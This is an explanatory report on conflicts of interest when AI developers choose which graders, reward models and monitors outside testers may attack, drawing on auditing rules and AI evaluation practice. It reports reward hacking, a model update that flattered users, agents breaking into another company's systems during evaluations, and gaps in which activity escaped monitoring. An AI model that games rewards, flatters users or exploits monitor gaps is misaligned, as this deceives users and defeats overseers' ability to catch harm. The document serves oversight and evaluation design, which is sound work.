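# Conflicts of interest in choosing which parts of an AI system are adversarially tested

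## What judging components do and where conflicts of interest enter

A judging component is any part of an AI system that scores, approves or flags a model's output. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, generate far more output than people could read, so they leave most of the judging to other software, and increasingly to other language models. These judges make mistakes. One way to find them is adversarial testing, which means deliberately searching for inputs or conditions that make a component fail. The company that built the judge has a stake in the result, but it often decides whether outsiders may run such a test, who those outsiders are, and whether an attack they report counts as a success.

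### Training, evaluation and monitoring

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word well across an enormous body of text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, each answer gets a score, and the training procedure changes the model's internal parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. People cannot score all the answers themselves, so developers often use a reward model, which is a model whose scores are used to train another model. The trained model will tend to produce more of whatever the reward model scores highly, whether or not a person would have approved.

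Evaluation comes next, or happens at the same time. The developer gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks, a grader marks the answers, and the developer counts the successes. Graders are also used in training tasks. Some are simple programs that run a piece of code and check the result. Others are language models that compare an answer with a key or a list of criteria. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists scale, speed and low cost as advantages of language-model graders. It also lists known faults, including verdicts that change with the wording of the instructions or the position of an answer.

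Grader and reward model are roles, and one model can fill both. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers trained a model on factual questions and used a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as the judge. GPT-4o received the question, the correct answer and the trained model's answer. The trained model got a reward of 1 if GPT-4o judged its answer correct, and 0 otherwise. The same version of GPT-4o then graded the trained model on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. A Google model graded it on a second benchmark, AA-Omniscience.

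A monitor is an oversight model that reads another model's actions or reasoning and flags what looks harmful. Developers can run monitors on models in everyday use. They can also run them during training to catch reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes how a judge model's score becomes a flag. The judge reads a generic description of how the evaluation works, which leaves out the particular hack, and gives a score from 0 to 10. The researchers then choose a threshold at which the judge wrongly flags 5% of the innocent cases in a validation sample. They set a separate threshold for each judge in each training environment because judges use different parts of the scale.

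A working monitor consists of a model, a set of instructions, a threshold and the sample of cases used to set that threshold. Changing any of these can alter what gets through, so a claim that the monitor was tested is incomplete without the version, instructions and threshold used.

### Attacking the judge instead of the judged model

Most adversarial testing of AI targets the model that users talk to. The tester looks for a request that makes the model produce something it should not. In a test of a judging component, the tester looks for an output that the component judges wrongly, whether or not the judged model behaved well. A grader might mark a false answer as correct or reject a sound one, and a monitor might let a harmful action pass or reject a harmless one.

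A tester attacking a chatbot can let a judge model decide whether the attack worked. When the judge itself is the target, its verdict is in doubt, so the tester needs a reference answer to compare it with, meaning a verdict obtained independently of the judge.

The reference answer for a sum or a date is easy to find, but the reference answer for "helpful" or "harmful" depends on what the judge was supposed to value. *JudgeProfile* (2026) argues that improving a judge's perception does not settle whose standards it should follow. The paper recommends stating which attributes a judge should prioritize and how it should resolve trade-offs between them, partly because explicit priorities are easier to audit. This matters for adversarial tests because, if nobody wrote the priorities down beforehand, a component's owner can answer almost any reported failure by saying that the judge was weighing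 something else.

### Stakes without bad faith

A conflict of interest is a stake in the result that could sway a decision. In medicine, the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* distinguishes a primary interest, such as the welfare of patients or the integrity of research, from secondary interests, which include money but also promotion, recognition and favours to colleagues. A conflict exists when circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will weigh too heavily, even if the person never gives way to it. Saying that someone has a conflict therefore describes their situation and does not accuse them of bad faith.

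People told they have a conflict of interest often reply that others should look at their motives or the quality of their decisions. According to the committee's chapter, outsiders can seldom establish motives, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Many of the people affected by the decisions cannot assess them, and the experts who can may do so only after the damage is done.

The second reply is stronger in computing than in medicine, because other people can sometimes rerun the test. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) discloses that its author is founding a company, Evaluator Integrity, to assess automated evaluators. Such a company stands to gain from papers that find automated judges unreliable. The paper adds that all its findings concern published versions of public open-source software, and that others can reproduce them without relying on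 the author or on any product. That is a good answer for open software, but it is harder to give for a developer's in-house monitor, because outsiders usually have no copy to test. The case also shows that testers have stakes of their own, which can bias them towards finding faults as well as towards missing them.

In AI development, the conflict of interest comes mostly from pressure to release on schedule. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe a structural conflict in which developers compete on capability, speed and market position while also deciding when their own systems are too risky to release. They write that this leads to, among other things, internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues find the same conflict wherever a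 company develops, conducts or interprets evaluations of its own models, and note that the boundaries between these activities can blur. Many outside evaluators also have a conflict of interest because they depend on developers for repeat business.

### Self-review, and why auditors may not do it

Self-review means judging work that one produced or helped to produce. Accountants have detailed rules about it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) looks first at four questions when it considers whether an auditor is independent of a client: whether the arrangement gives the two a mutual or conflicting interest, has the auditor act as the client's management or employee, makes the auditor the client's advocate, or has accountants audit their own work.

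The SEC's *Final Rule* on auditor independence explains in its passage on bookkeeping that people find it hard to stay objective about their own work or their firm's, especially when finding an error would cast doubt on bookkeeping the firm had sold. Even when there is no fraud, an auditor who finds a mistake in books kept by their own firm also finds fault with the firm's work, so each discovery works against the auditor's own interests.

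IESBA, the board that writes the international code of ethics for accountants, treats self-review as a threat separate from financial self-interest. A person with no money at stake can still review their own work badly. IESBA's definition also covers work by anyone else in the same firm, so giving the review to a colleague does not remove the threat. For most audit clients, the firm may be able to reduce the threat to an acceptable level, for instance by having someone who took no part in the earlier work review it. For public interest entities, which include listed companies, IESBA considers no safeguard sufficient and bars the firm from providing any service that might create a self-review threat to the audit.

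The parallel with AI is limited because a developer is not an audit firm, and it has good reasons to keep attacking its own grader. It knows the component best, and Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that much of the expertise and data for building evaluations sits in private companies. Brundage and colleagues add that outsiders may be free of conflicts but often lack the access they need to assess risk. A ban on self-testing would therefore exclude most of the available knowledge. The accounting rules support the narrower conclusion that an owner's verdict on its own component should not be final once other people rely on that component.

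### Four roles in a test

An adversarial test of a judging component involves four roles. The owner built or operates the component. The scope setter lists the components, versions and conditions that testers may probe. The tester carries out the attacks. The adjudicator decides whether an attack showed a failure and how serious the failure was. In purely internal testing, one organisation fills all four roles.

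Setting the scope is a more powerful role than it sounds. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the planning stage of risk management determines which impacts get attention, which parties take part and how success is measured. An owner who also sets the scope can leave out the weakest component, so the tester won't report its failures and the adjudicator won't rule on them.

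A subtler conflict arises when the owner is also the adjudicator. In an invented case, a company builds a monitor for coding agents and invites an outside group to attack it. The testers present the monitor with 200 harmful actions. It flags 160 and misses 40, a catch rate of 80%. The company adjudicates the results itself. Its engineers review the 40 misses and honestly conclude, with an argument for each, that 25 were not really harmful because they were too minor, too far-fetched or outside the policy. Excluding those 25 raises the catch rate to 91% (160 of 175).

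Nobody reviewed the 160 catches in the same way, because nobody had a reason to. If the engineers had done so and thrown out the same proportion, five in every eight, they would have removed 100 catches and left 60 out of 75, which is 80% again. The whole improvement would then have come from the choice of which cases to doubt. Some of it might be real, since a good monitor passes harmless actions more often than harmful ones, and the testers may have mislabelled some harmless actions as harmful. Only a review of both the catches and the misses can settle this, and an adjudicator with no stake in the monitor has no reason to review only the misses.

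### Verdicts that become evidence

All of this would apply to a test of any product, but judging components are a special case because people use their verdicts as evidence about other systems. A flaw in a grader can therefore affect every result it has marked. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, most existing pipelines either treat a judge's outputs as the truth or adjust them with rules of thumb, without modelling how often the judge errs.

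In the factual-question experiment described earlier, GPT-4o supplied the training rewards and also marked SimpleQA. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* warns that a less capable judge may mark long but wrong answers as correct and so mislead the training, though it does not report that GPT-4o did this. A consistent error in GPT-4o's marking could have raised both the rewards and the benchmark score, making the trained model appear to improve. The second benchmark used a different judge, which provided a partial check.

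A lenient judge often benefits the developer's own next model, because a grader that the developer tests now may later mark that model. A generous grader makes the model look more capable, and a monitor that misses things makes it look safer. This closely fits IESBA's test for self-review. Before a firm takes on other work for an audit client, it has to consider whether the results will feed into the accounts on which it will later give an opinion, and whether its audit team will evaluate or rely on that work. Both conditions are met when a developer tests a grader and then uses it to evaluate its own model.

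The developer's conflict of interest is stronger for some components than for others. A faulty reward model makes the developer's own product worse, so the developer has a strong reason to look for faults in it. The developer has much less to lose in the short run from a lenient grader that produces a published score, or from a monitor that misses bad behavior but is cited as evidence of safety. The people these faults would harm are mostly outside the company. The case for separating the four roles is therefore strongest for components whose results the developer reports to outsiders.

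### The decisions in order

Anyone who organises or reviews such a test has to settle a series of questions, and the early answers limit the later ones.

1. Which judging components exist, and which results depend on each? A component that nobody has listed cannot enter the scope.
2. Who sets the scope, and who can change it once testing has begun?
3. Which components should the testers attack when the budget does not stretch to all of them?
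4. Who does the testing, and who pays them?
5. Does any model judge its own output, or a close relative's? Self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output higher than its quality warrants, can then distort the verdict without any human stake.
6. Who rules on whether a component was wrong, and against which reference answer?
7. What does the published account disclose about the parts that the testers attacked, the parts that they never reached and the findings that someone withheld?

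## Listing the judging components and what depends on each

An inventory of judging components is a table with one row per component. Each row needs to list at least the component's owner, the model it runs on, the decisions that use its verdicts, the people who gain if it looks sound, and the date an outsider last attacked it.

### Working backwards from decisions

It is safer to build the inventory from decisions than to ask each team to list its judges, because teams tend to forget filters and test scripts that they don't think of as judges. For every release, published score and training run, the person drawing up the inventory asks which verdicts people relied on and which component produced each one.

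OpenAI described its release decisions in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Some safety evaluations could block a launch at the time, but evaluations of hallucination and deception mostly served to track progress. Two graders can therefore look alike but differ greatly in how much they affect decisions, and only the entry for decisions shows the difference.

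According to the post, OpenAI also trains with several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the model. The withdrawn update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. A single row labelled "reward model" would not show a change like this, so each signal needs its own row, with its weight.

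The inventory should also state where each component runs, because even an excellent judge can't catch anything in traffic that never reaches it. In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began deploying models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. Those classifiers did not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback platforms until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on the company's risk report. Roughly 50,000 people had access through the platforms.

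*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap at OpenAI. The company had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic. In July 2026, during cybersecurity evaluations, its internal agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's monitors of model reasoning did not run on those evaluations, which shows that a company can report high coverage of one kind of activity and still have a gap in another.

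One name can also cover several components. A monitor's flags may pass through filters and a summarizing step before a person reads them, and each stage can lose a true alarm. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has acknowledged it had not extensively evaluated the summarizing and human-review stages of its pipeline. Anthropic also corrected its 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview to clarify that its adversarial testing had covered one key component of a monitoring system, not the full system. The entry for the last attack should therefore name the part that testers attacked as well as its version.

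Outsiders can rarely draw up such a list on their own. In March 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, carried out the first embedded assessment of a developer's internal systems, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitors of internal agents and found that some traffic escaped monitoring altogether. METR described one of the causes as "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to become continuous, but their proposal does not cover models that evaluate other models, so a developer could follow it in full and still leave its graders unexamined.

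### Eight components at a hypothetical developer

The table below is an invented developer's inventory. The "flagship" is the developer's most capable model. The unit-test grader is an ordinary program, not a language model. The training-environment screen reads practice tasks before training begins and flags those that would reward cheating. The product safety classifier blocks dangerous requests and answers in the public chatbot.

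| Component | Owner | Underlying model | Decisions that use its verdicts | Who gains if it looks sound | Last outside attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward model | Training team | Previous flagship | How every new model learns to answer | Training team, until users notice a worse product | Never |
| Harmlessness reward model | Training team | Previous flagship | How every new model learns to refuse | Training team, which avoids a delay | Never |
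| Unit-test grader for code | Coding team | None | Rewards in coding practice; published coding score | Coding team and sales staff | Never |
| Capability benchmark grader | Evaluation team | Current flagship | One published benchmark score | Sales staff and investors | Never |
| Safety evaluation grader | Safety team | Current flagship | Whether to release a model; published safety report | Whole company, which releases on schedule | 14 months ago, earlier version |
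| Training-environment screen | Training team | Current flagship | Which tasks enter training | Training team, which keeps the tasks it built | Never |
| Monitor of internal agents | Security team | Small model from the flagship's line | Which agent actions staff review; safety claims about internal use | Whole company, which can give agents more freedom | 7 months ago, one part only |
| Product safety classifier | Product team | Small model trained for this task | What the chatbot blocks; published safety report | Whole company, until users or the press expose a fault | Last month |

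Comparing the rows shows that the current flagship underlies the benchmark grader, the safety evaluation grader and the environment screen, so one weakness in it could affect a published score, a release decision and the next model's training at once. Five of the eight components have never faced an outside attack. The most recent outside attack was on the product safety classifier, probably because anyone with an account can attack it without asking the developer.

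The screen can also affect future graders, which its row doesn't show. If it lets through tasks that reward cheating, the next flagship may learn to cheat, and the developer may then build its next generation of graders on that flagship.

### How a weaker judge can look like a safer model

Suppose the safety evaluation grader marks 10,000 answers from a model, of which 500, or 5%, are harmful. The grader's sensitivity, the share of harmful answers it flags, is 0.90. Its specificity, the share of acceptable answers it passes, is 0.99. It therefore flags 450 of the 500 harmful answers and 95 of the 9,500 acceptable ones. The developer counts 545 flags and reports a failure rate of 5.45%.

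In general, let p be the true failure rate, q the reported rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Real failures make up a share p of the outputs, and the grader flags a fraction Se of them. Acceptable outputs make up the remaining 1 − p, and the grader wrongly flags a fraction 1 − Sp of them. Adding the two gives the reported rate:

q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

Anyone who knows the grader's two error rates can work backwards. Collecting the terms in p gives q = p(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and therefore:

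p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With the figures above, the correction gives (0.0545 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 5%, which is the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose the developer trains a new model that fails just as often but less obviously. The grader has not changed, but it catches only half of these subtler failures, so its sensitivity on the new model's outputs is 0.50. Out of 10,000 answers, it flags 250 harmful and 95 acceptable ones, and the developer reports 3.45%. A careful developer then applies the correction, using the sensitivity of 0.90 that it measured on the old model, and gets (0.0345 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89, or 2.75%.

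The true rate is still 5%. The raw figures fall by more than a third and the corrected figures fall by 45%, so the correction enlarges the false improvement. When specificity stays the same, the corrected estimate equals the true rate multiplied by the new value of Se + Sp − 1 and divided by the old one. Here that is 5% × 0.49 / 0.89.

The correction is still worth making when the error rates are current. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that it remains unbiased even if failures are more or less common in the test than in the sample used to measure the judge, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. (The paper counts correct answers and this example counts failures, so the two terms are swapped.) On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, the correction reduced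 the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models studied.

The condition can fail badly when a developer compares two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used one judge to mark biology answers from two models whose true scores were known. Se + Sp − 1 was 0.53 for the first model and 0.18 for the second. The second model was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 11.5 points behind, and a correction that used one set of error rates for both models put it 21.8 points behind. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model before sharing error rates between them. An inventory can support this by recording which model's outputs the owner last used to measure each judge.

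A team would probably notice a loss of specificity sooner. If the grader's sensitivity stayed at 0.90 and its specificity fell from 0.99 to 0.95, the reported failure rate would rise from 5.45% to 9.25%. Seeing that rate before a release, the team would have good reason to inspect the flagged answers, and it would find the false alarms. It would have no such reason if the rate were 3.45%, and the failures the grader missed would not be among the flagged answers anyway.

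### Errors that training magnifies

An error in an evaluation's grader affects the model's score but not the model itself, so once someone finds the error, the developer can fix the grader and regrade the saved answers. When a reward model scores some outputs too highly, training reinforces those outputs, so the error changes the model being trained.

A rough calculation shows how fast this can happen. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a quirk that the reward model always wrongly gives the top score. If the reward model were used only for grading, it would misjudge 1% of answers. In training, the model writes 16 answers to each question, and the chance that at least one contains the quirk is 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%. If training taught the model to imitate only the highest-scoring answer, the quirk would appear in about 15% of its answers after one round and about 92% after the next.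 Real training moves in smaller steps and also learns from the other answers, so the rise would be slower.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a reward model is safe to train on. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons collected from people while training concentrates on the outputs where the reward model's error is largest. Training can also carry a model towards unfamiliar outputs, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that reward signals become highly unreliable where the judge's training data was sparse.

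*CriticHack* (2026) found this problem in robots trained with a reward model that scores images of their movements. Developers commonly trust such a reward model if it separates successes from failures and if the robot succeeds more often during training. The reward model passed both checks in cases where training also made the robot handle the wrong object more often. Most of the untrained robot's failures made little progress and scored low, but picking up the wrong object looked like progress and scored higher than competing attempts. The paper recommends checking before training how the reward model scores the failures the robot already makes.

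*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on training and argues that some matter less than others and some can even help. Scoring a bad output above the best one can lead to reward hacking. Giving a bad output a middling score can slow training, because the model may stall around that output. A tester who reports only how many outputs a reward model misjudges leaves out how those outputs score against the alternatives, which is what the developer most needs to know.

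An error in a reward signal can have far-reaching effects. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to favor answers containing those words over other answers to the same problem. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

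The habit then spread to samples without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions grew at nearly the same relative rate during training. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5, a later model that never offered the personality. The company removed the reward signal and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the habit. OpenAI was investigating its own component under favorable conditions, because the fault was harmless and staff could search for it by name. An undeserved reward for sounding certain, for example, would be much harder to trace.

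Any component that supplies rewards can shape the model in this way, including the unit-test grader in the example. A monitor would also supply rewards if the developer trained a model to avoid its flags. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic says it does not do this with the training monitor it tested. The entry for decisions should record any use of the component in training.

### Ranking the components

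An outside test is most useful where a fault would do the most damage and nobody is likely to have found it already. Suppose a component has a serious fault with probability f, the owner's checks would find and fix it with probability d, and the people who rely on the component lose L if the fault remains. The expected loss is f × (1 − d) × L. Nobody knows f before the test, so a first ranking can treat it as equal for all components and order them by (1 − d) × L.

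L depends on what relies on the component. Owners have less reason to look for faults when a clean result benefits them, so the owner's gain can stand in for 1 − d, which the inventory doesn't measure directly. The rule is to score each component from 1 to 3 on dependence and on the owner's gain, multiply the two scores, and start with the highest product.

A dependence score of 1 means the verdicts feed a single figure that the developer can recalculate. A 2 means they inform several such figures or an internal decision that is easy to reverse, and a 3 means they shape a model through training or people rely on them to prevent serious harm. A gain score of 1 means a fault soon hurts the owner, a 2 means the owner and outsiders share the harm, and a 3 means the harm falls mainly on outsiders while the owner benefits from the clean result.

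| Component | Dependence | Owner's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation grader | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Monitor of internal agents | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Harmlessness reward model | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Unit-test grader for code | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Training-environment screen | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Product safety classifier | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Helpfulness reward model | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Capability benchmark grader | 1 | 3 | 3 |

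These scores are rough judgments, and multiplying them gives an order of priority, not a measure of risk. Adding them would produce the same order. The date of the last outside attack can break ties, because a recent attack makes an unnoticed fault less likely. On that basis, the product safety classifier ranks behind the other three components that score 6. The cost of each test also affects which tests a limited budget should cover.

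The low score for the helpfulness reward model is the most debatable. It depends on users punishing a bad product quickly. OpenAI did begin withdrawing its flattering update three days after finishing the rollout, but users in small-scale tests before the launch had seemed to like it. A fault that pleases users can last a long time, so a developer that trains heavily on user ratings should score this component's gain at 2 or 3.

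The owner also has a stake in the scores, because a low score keeps outsiders away from the component. Someone outside the owning team should therefore fill in the column for gain. If that person and the owner disagree, the higher score should stand, because scoring a component too low may leave a serious fault in place, while scoring it too high may only waste a test.

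## Deciding who sets the scope of the test

With an inventory and a ranking, an organizer knows which judging components most need an outside attack, but somebody still has to decide which of them testers may touch. The outer limit of a scope is the set of components, versions and records open to testers, and its focus is what they spend their time on within that limit. A developer can set the outer limit and leave the focus to the testers, so a reader who learns that testers choose their own priorities still doesn't know who set the outer limit.

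Five ways of setting the scope of a test have been proposed or used. The developer can decide alone, or it can agree on the scope with the evaluator beforehand. The evaluator can decide, and the developer may refuse a request only for a stated reason. An oversight body can check the evaluator's plan while an arbitrator settles disputes. Or researchers can test without asking anyone, limited only by which parts of the system they can access.

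### The developer decides

Developers mostly set the scope of testing today. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the companies building the most advanced models largely control what is tested, who tests it, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results.

There is a reasonable case for letting the developer set the scope. The developer knows where its components are and how they fit together, and it bears much of the loss if giving testers access causes harm. Charnock and colleagues note that attackers who obtained an evaluator's access could steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), remove its safety controls or plant hidden faults. Tests on a live monitor can set off false alarms and interrupt real work. Testing judging components,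 such as monitors, carries another risk, because a detailed account of what a monitor misses is useful to anyone trying to get past it.

A developer has reason to open to testing the parts of its system that it expects to pass. Charnock and colleagues warn of this selection effect when reviews happen at the developer's discretion. The choice of question can have the same effect. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about critical safety capabilities and safeguards. If the purpose is to check the developer's claims, whoever chooses those claims also sets the scope. The developer's superior knowledge of the system is also a weaker reason to let it set the scope when the fault is one it doesn't know about.

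Publishing the limits a developer set on a test is enough only when readers understand what was left out and can discount the result accordingly. Few outsiders would notice if a report on a monitor never mentioned the filter that the monitor's flags pass through afterwards.

The security argument is sound, but it mostly concerns how testers work rather than which component they should attack. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked under escort during a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August 2026. They used OpenAI's own devices, which never left the premises. Testers could attack a grader under the same conditions.

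### Developer and evaluator agree the scope beforehand

OpenAI said in a November 2026 announcement, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, that each engagement begins with an agreed scope and the access, resources and safety arrangements that a rigorous assessment needs.

Charnock and colleagues point out that a firm hiring people to break into its network first agrees with them on the rules of engagement. An AI developer and an evaluator that agree on access in advance can likewise plan their staff and time. The evaluator learns whether the access is good enough before committing, and can walk away if it isn't. A written list of the agreed access also makes it harder for the developer to restrict it once the findings are unfavorable.

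But the developer and the evaluator don't bargain as equals. The developer can usually do without any particular evaluator, while the evaluator can get access to the developer's monitor only from the developer. The evaluator also can't ask for a component it has never heard of. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired, wrote that in his last week there he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and scope. By then, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly promised assessors "employee-like" access. As a dismissed employee, Balesni has his own reasons to criticize OpenAI, but his account fits what the assessors have since published about their terms.

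The best response is to let the assessor request more access during the assessment and to publish the developer's answers. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes such terms. Transluce's staff can request more access as they work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Making refusals public should deter poorly justified ones, but it won't deter a developer that fears the finding more than the embarrassment of refusing.

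### The evaluator decides unless the developer gives a reason

Charnock and colleagues would shift the burden of justification from the evaluator to the developer. The evaluator would start with the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. It would get any further access it requests unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and shares that reason with the evaluator.

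The main argument for this rule is that evaluators often learn what to ask for only after they have access. METR and Redwood Research found this when they investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. They asked OpenAI how it had assembled the data they were reading, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts because the first had gaps. Their visit was planned for two days but lasted six. Even then, the transcripts were missing about 10% of the agents' activity, by their estimate. If the scope had been fixed on the first day, they would have worked from a less complete record and might not have known what was missing.

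But an open-ended right to ask is expensive. The AI-assisted analysis in that investigation covered roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and cost about $400,000 in model usage fees. Evaluators with broad access also learn things outside their assignment, and some may later work for a competitor. As long as hosting evaluators is voluntary, a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse to host any. Charnock and colleagues' own examples from other industries include limits on scope. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors keep to agreed "strategic points" within declared nuclear sites, and the European Central Bank's inspectors work to a scope defined in advance.

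Charnock and colleagues address the worry about secrets with logged access, supervision and cooling-off periods, during which an evaluator may not join a competitor. An evaluator bound by these terms could be a smaller risk than an employee, who may be free to leave for a rival. The inspection examples are also a weaker concession than they seem, because a bank can't refuse a visit from its supervisor. The remaining problem is who judges the reason for a refusal. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the parties may disagree about whether a request is necessary, and because the developer controls access, an unresolved disagreement leaves the evaluator without it.

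### An oversight body checks the plan and an arbitrator settles disputes

Kalkar and colleagues propose that an independent verification organization, a licensed body of experts, check whether an AI system meets set requirements. Before testing, the organization would record a plan naming the question, the version of the system, its intended use, the people it affects, the methods, and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. A separate oversight body would decide whether the information requested was proportionate to the question and the risk.

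If the evaluator later needs more material, it records the request, the reason for it and how the material's absence affects the assessment. A company that objects must propose an alternative. If the two can't agree, an arbitration authority makes a binding decision on whether the company must comply or the alternative is sufficient. The evaluator reports any gap that remains.

The scheme would accept "insufficient evidence" as a valid result, which may be its most useful detail. If a test can only pass or fail a component, the owner gains by withholding records, because a tester can't find faults without something to examine.

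One objection is that these institutions barely exist. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that much of the structure and knowledge is missing, even as companies hurry to sign agreements with evaluators of their choice. A California law of September 2026 lets the state designate verification organizations but doesn't require developers to use them. Reviewing every change of scope would also take time, and developers alter their monitors continuously. An overseer would have to recruit technical staff from a small pool that already overlaps with the people who work for the companies and their contractors.

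A scheme similar to the one Kalkar and colleagues propose is already in use. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers who want data from large online platforms must show that their request is necessary and proportionate, and the platform may ask for changes if it offers another way to meet the need. Evaluators could also adopt three parts of the proposal now, without any new institution: the plan written in advance, the log of requests and the verdict of insufficient evidence.

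Formal authority doesn't guarantee access, though. When Michigan's auditor general asked the state's unemployment agency for data on its automated system, the agency depended on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, and failed to supply credible, complete and timely data. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that the law should require developers to share information with whoever evaluates a deployed system. A company that uses another firm's model to grade its own also depends on an outside developer, because it can't inspect the other firm's model.

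### Researchers test without an invitation

Uninvited testing avoids the negotiation because the developer doesn't pick the target or approve the staff, and doesn't hear about the test until it is over. Researchers need protection, though, because attacking a product can breach its terms of use. Charnock and colleagues report that Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds in 2024: a legal safe harbor, under which a developer promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and a technical one, under which it doesn't suspend their accounts. The US cybersecurity agency CISA already recommends that organizations inviting reports of security flaws make the legal promise.

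Outside researchers can't access many of the components that judge an AI system's behavior. They can attack a public safety classifier, but not the harmlessness reward model, the release grader or the monitor of internal agents, and legal protection doesn't give them access. Such protection can also be abused, since a person seeking dangerous answers can claim to be testing the filter.

Supporters can address the concern about abuse by making protection depend on conduct, such as prompt private reporting. They can only partly answer the objection about limited reach, because uninvited testing works well only on what a developer exposes. Outsiders can freely test published graders and reward models. A released model's behavior may also hint at what its reward model scored highly, but tracing the cause usually takes training records that only the developer has.

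Legal protection matters for invited testers too. Charnock and colleagues suggest writing a safe harbor into the evaluation agreement, on condition that evaluators stay within the authorized scope. Testers who follow an unexpected finding into a neighboring component may therefore lose their protection, so the agreement needs a quick way to extend the scope.

### What IEEE 1012 and DORA say about who chooses

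Engineers faced this question long before language models. IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers the work of checking that a system meets its requirements and serves its purpose. An annex on independent checking divides independence into three parts:

- Technical independence means that the reviewers took no part in development. They form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools where they can.
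- Managerial independence means that an organization separate from both the developers and the program's managers is responsible for the review. It selects the parts of the system to analyze and test, chooses the techniques and the schedule, and decides which problems to pursue. It reports its findings without needing the developers' approval.
- Financial independence means that someone outside the development organization controls the review's budget, so nobody can starve the review of money.

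Under this standard, independence includes choosing what to examine. An evaluator with separate staff and funding that attacks only what the developer selected would have technical and financial independence but lack an essential part of managerial independence. The standard also recognizes weaker arrangements. In the least independent, called "embedded", the reviewers come from the development organization and work beside the developers. An embedded assessment of an AI company, by contrast, brings in outsiders.

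The principle applies to graders and monitors without much trouble, but IEEE 1012 suits projects in which a customer or program office commissions the system, has authority over the developer and can appoint a reviewer. An AI company building its own reward model has no such customer. The standard also assumes there are requirements to check against, and a reward model for helpfulness may have no full written specification.

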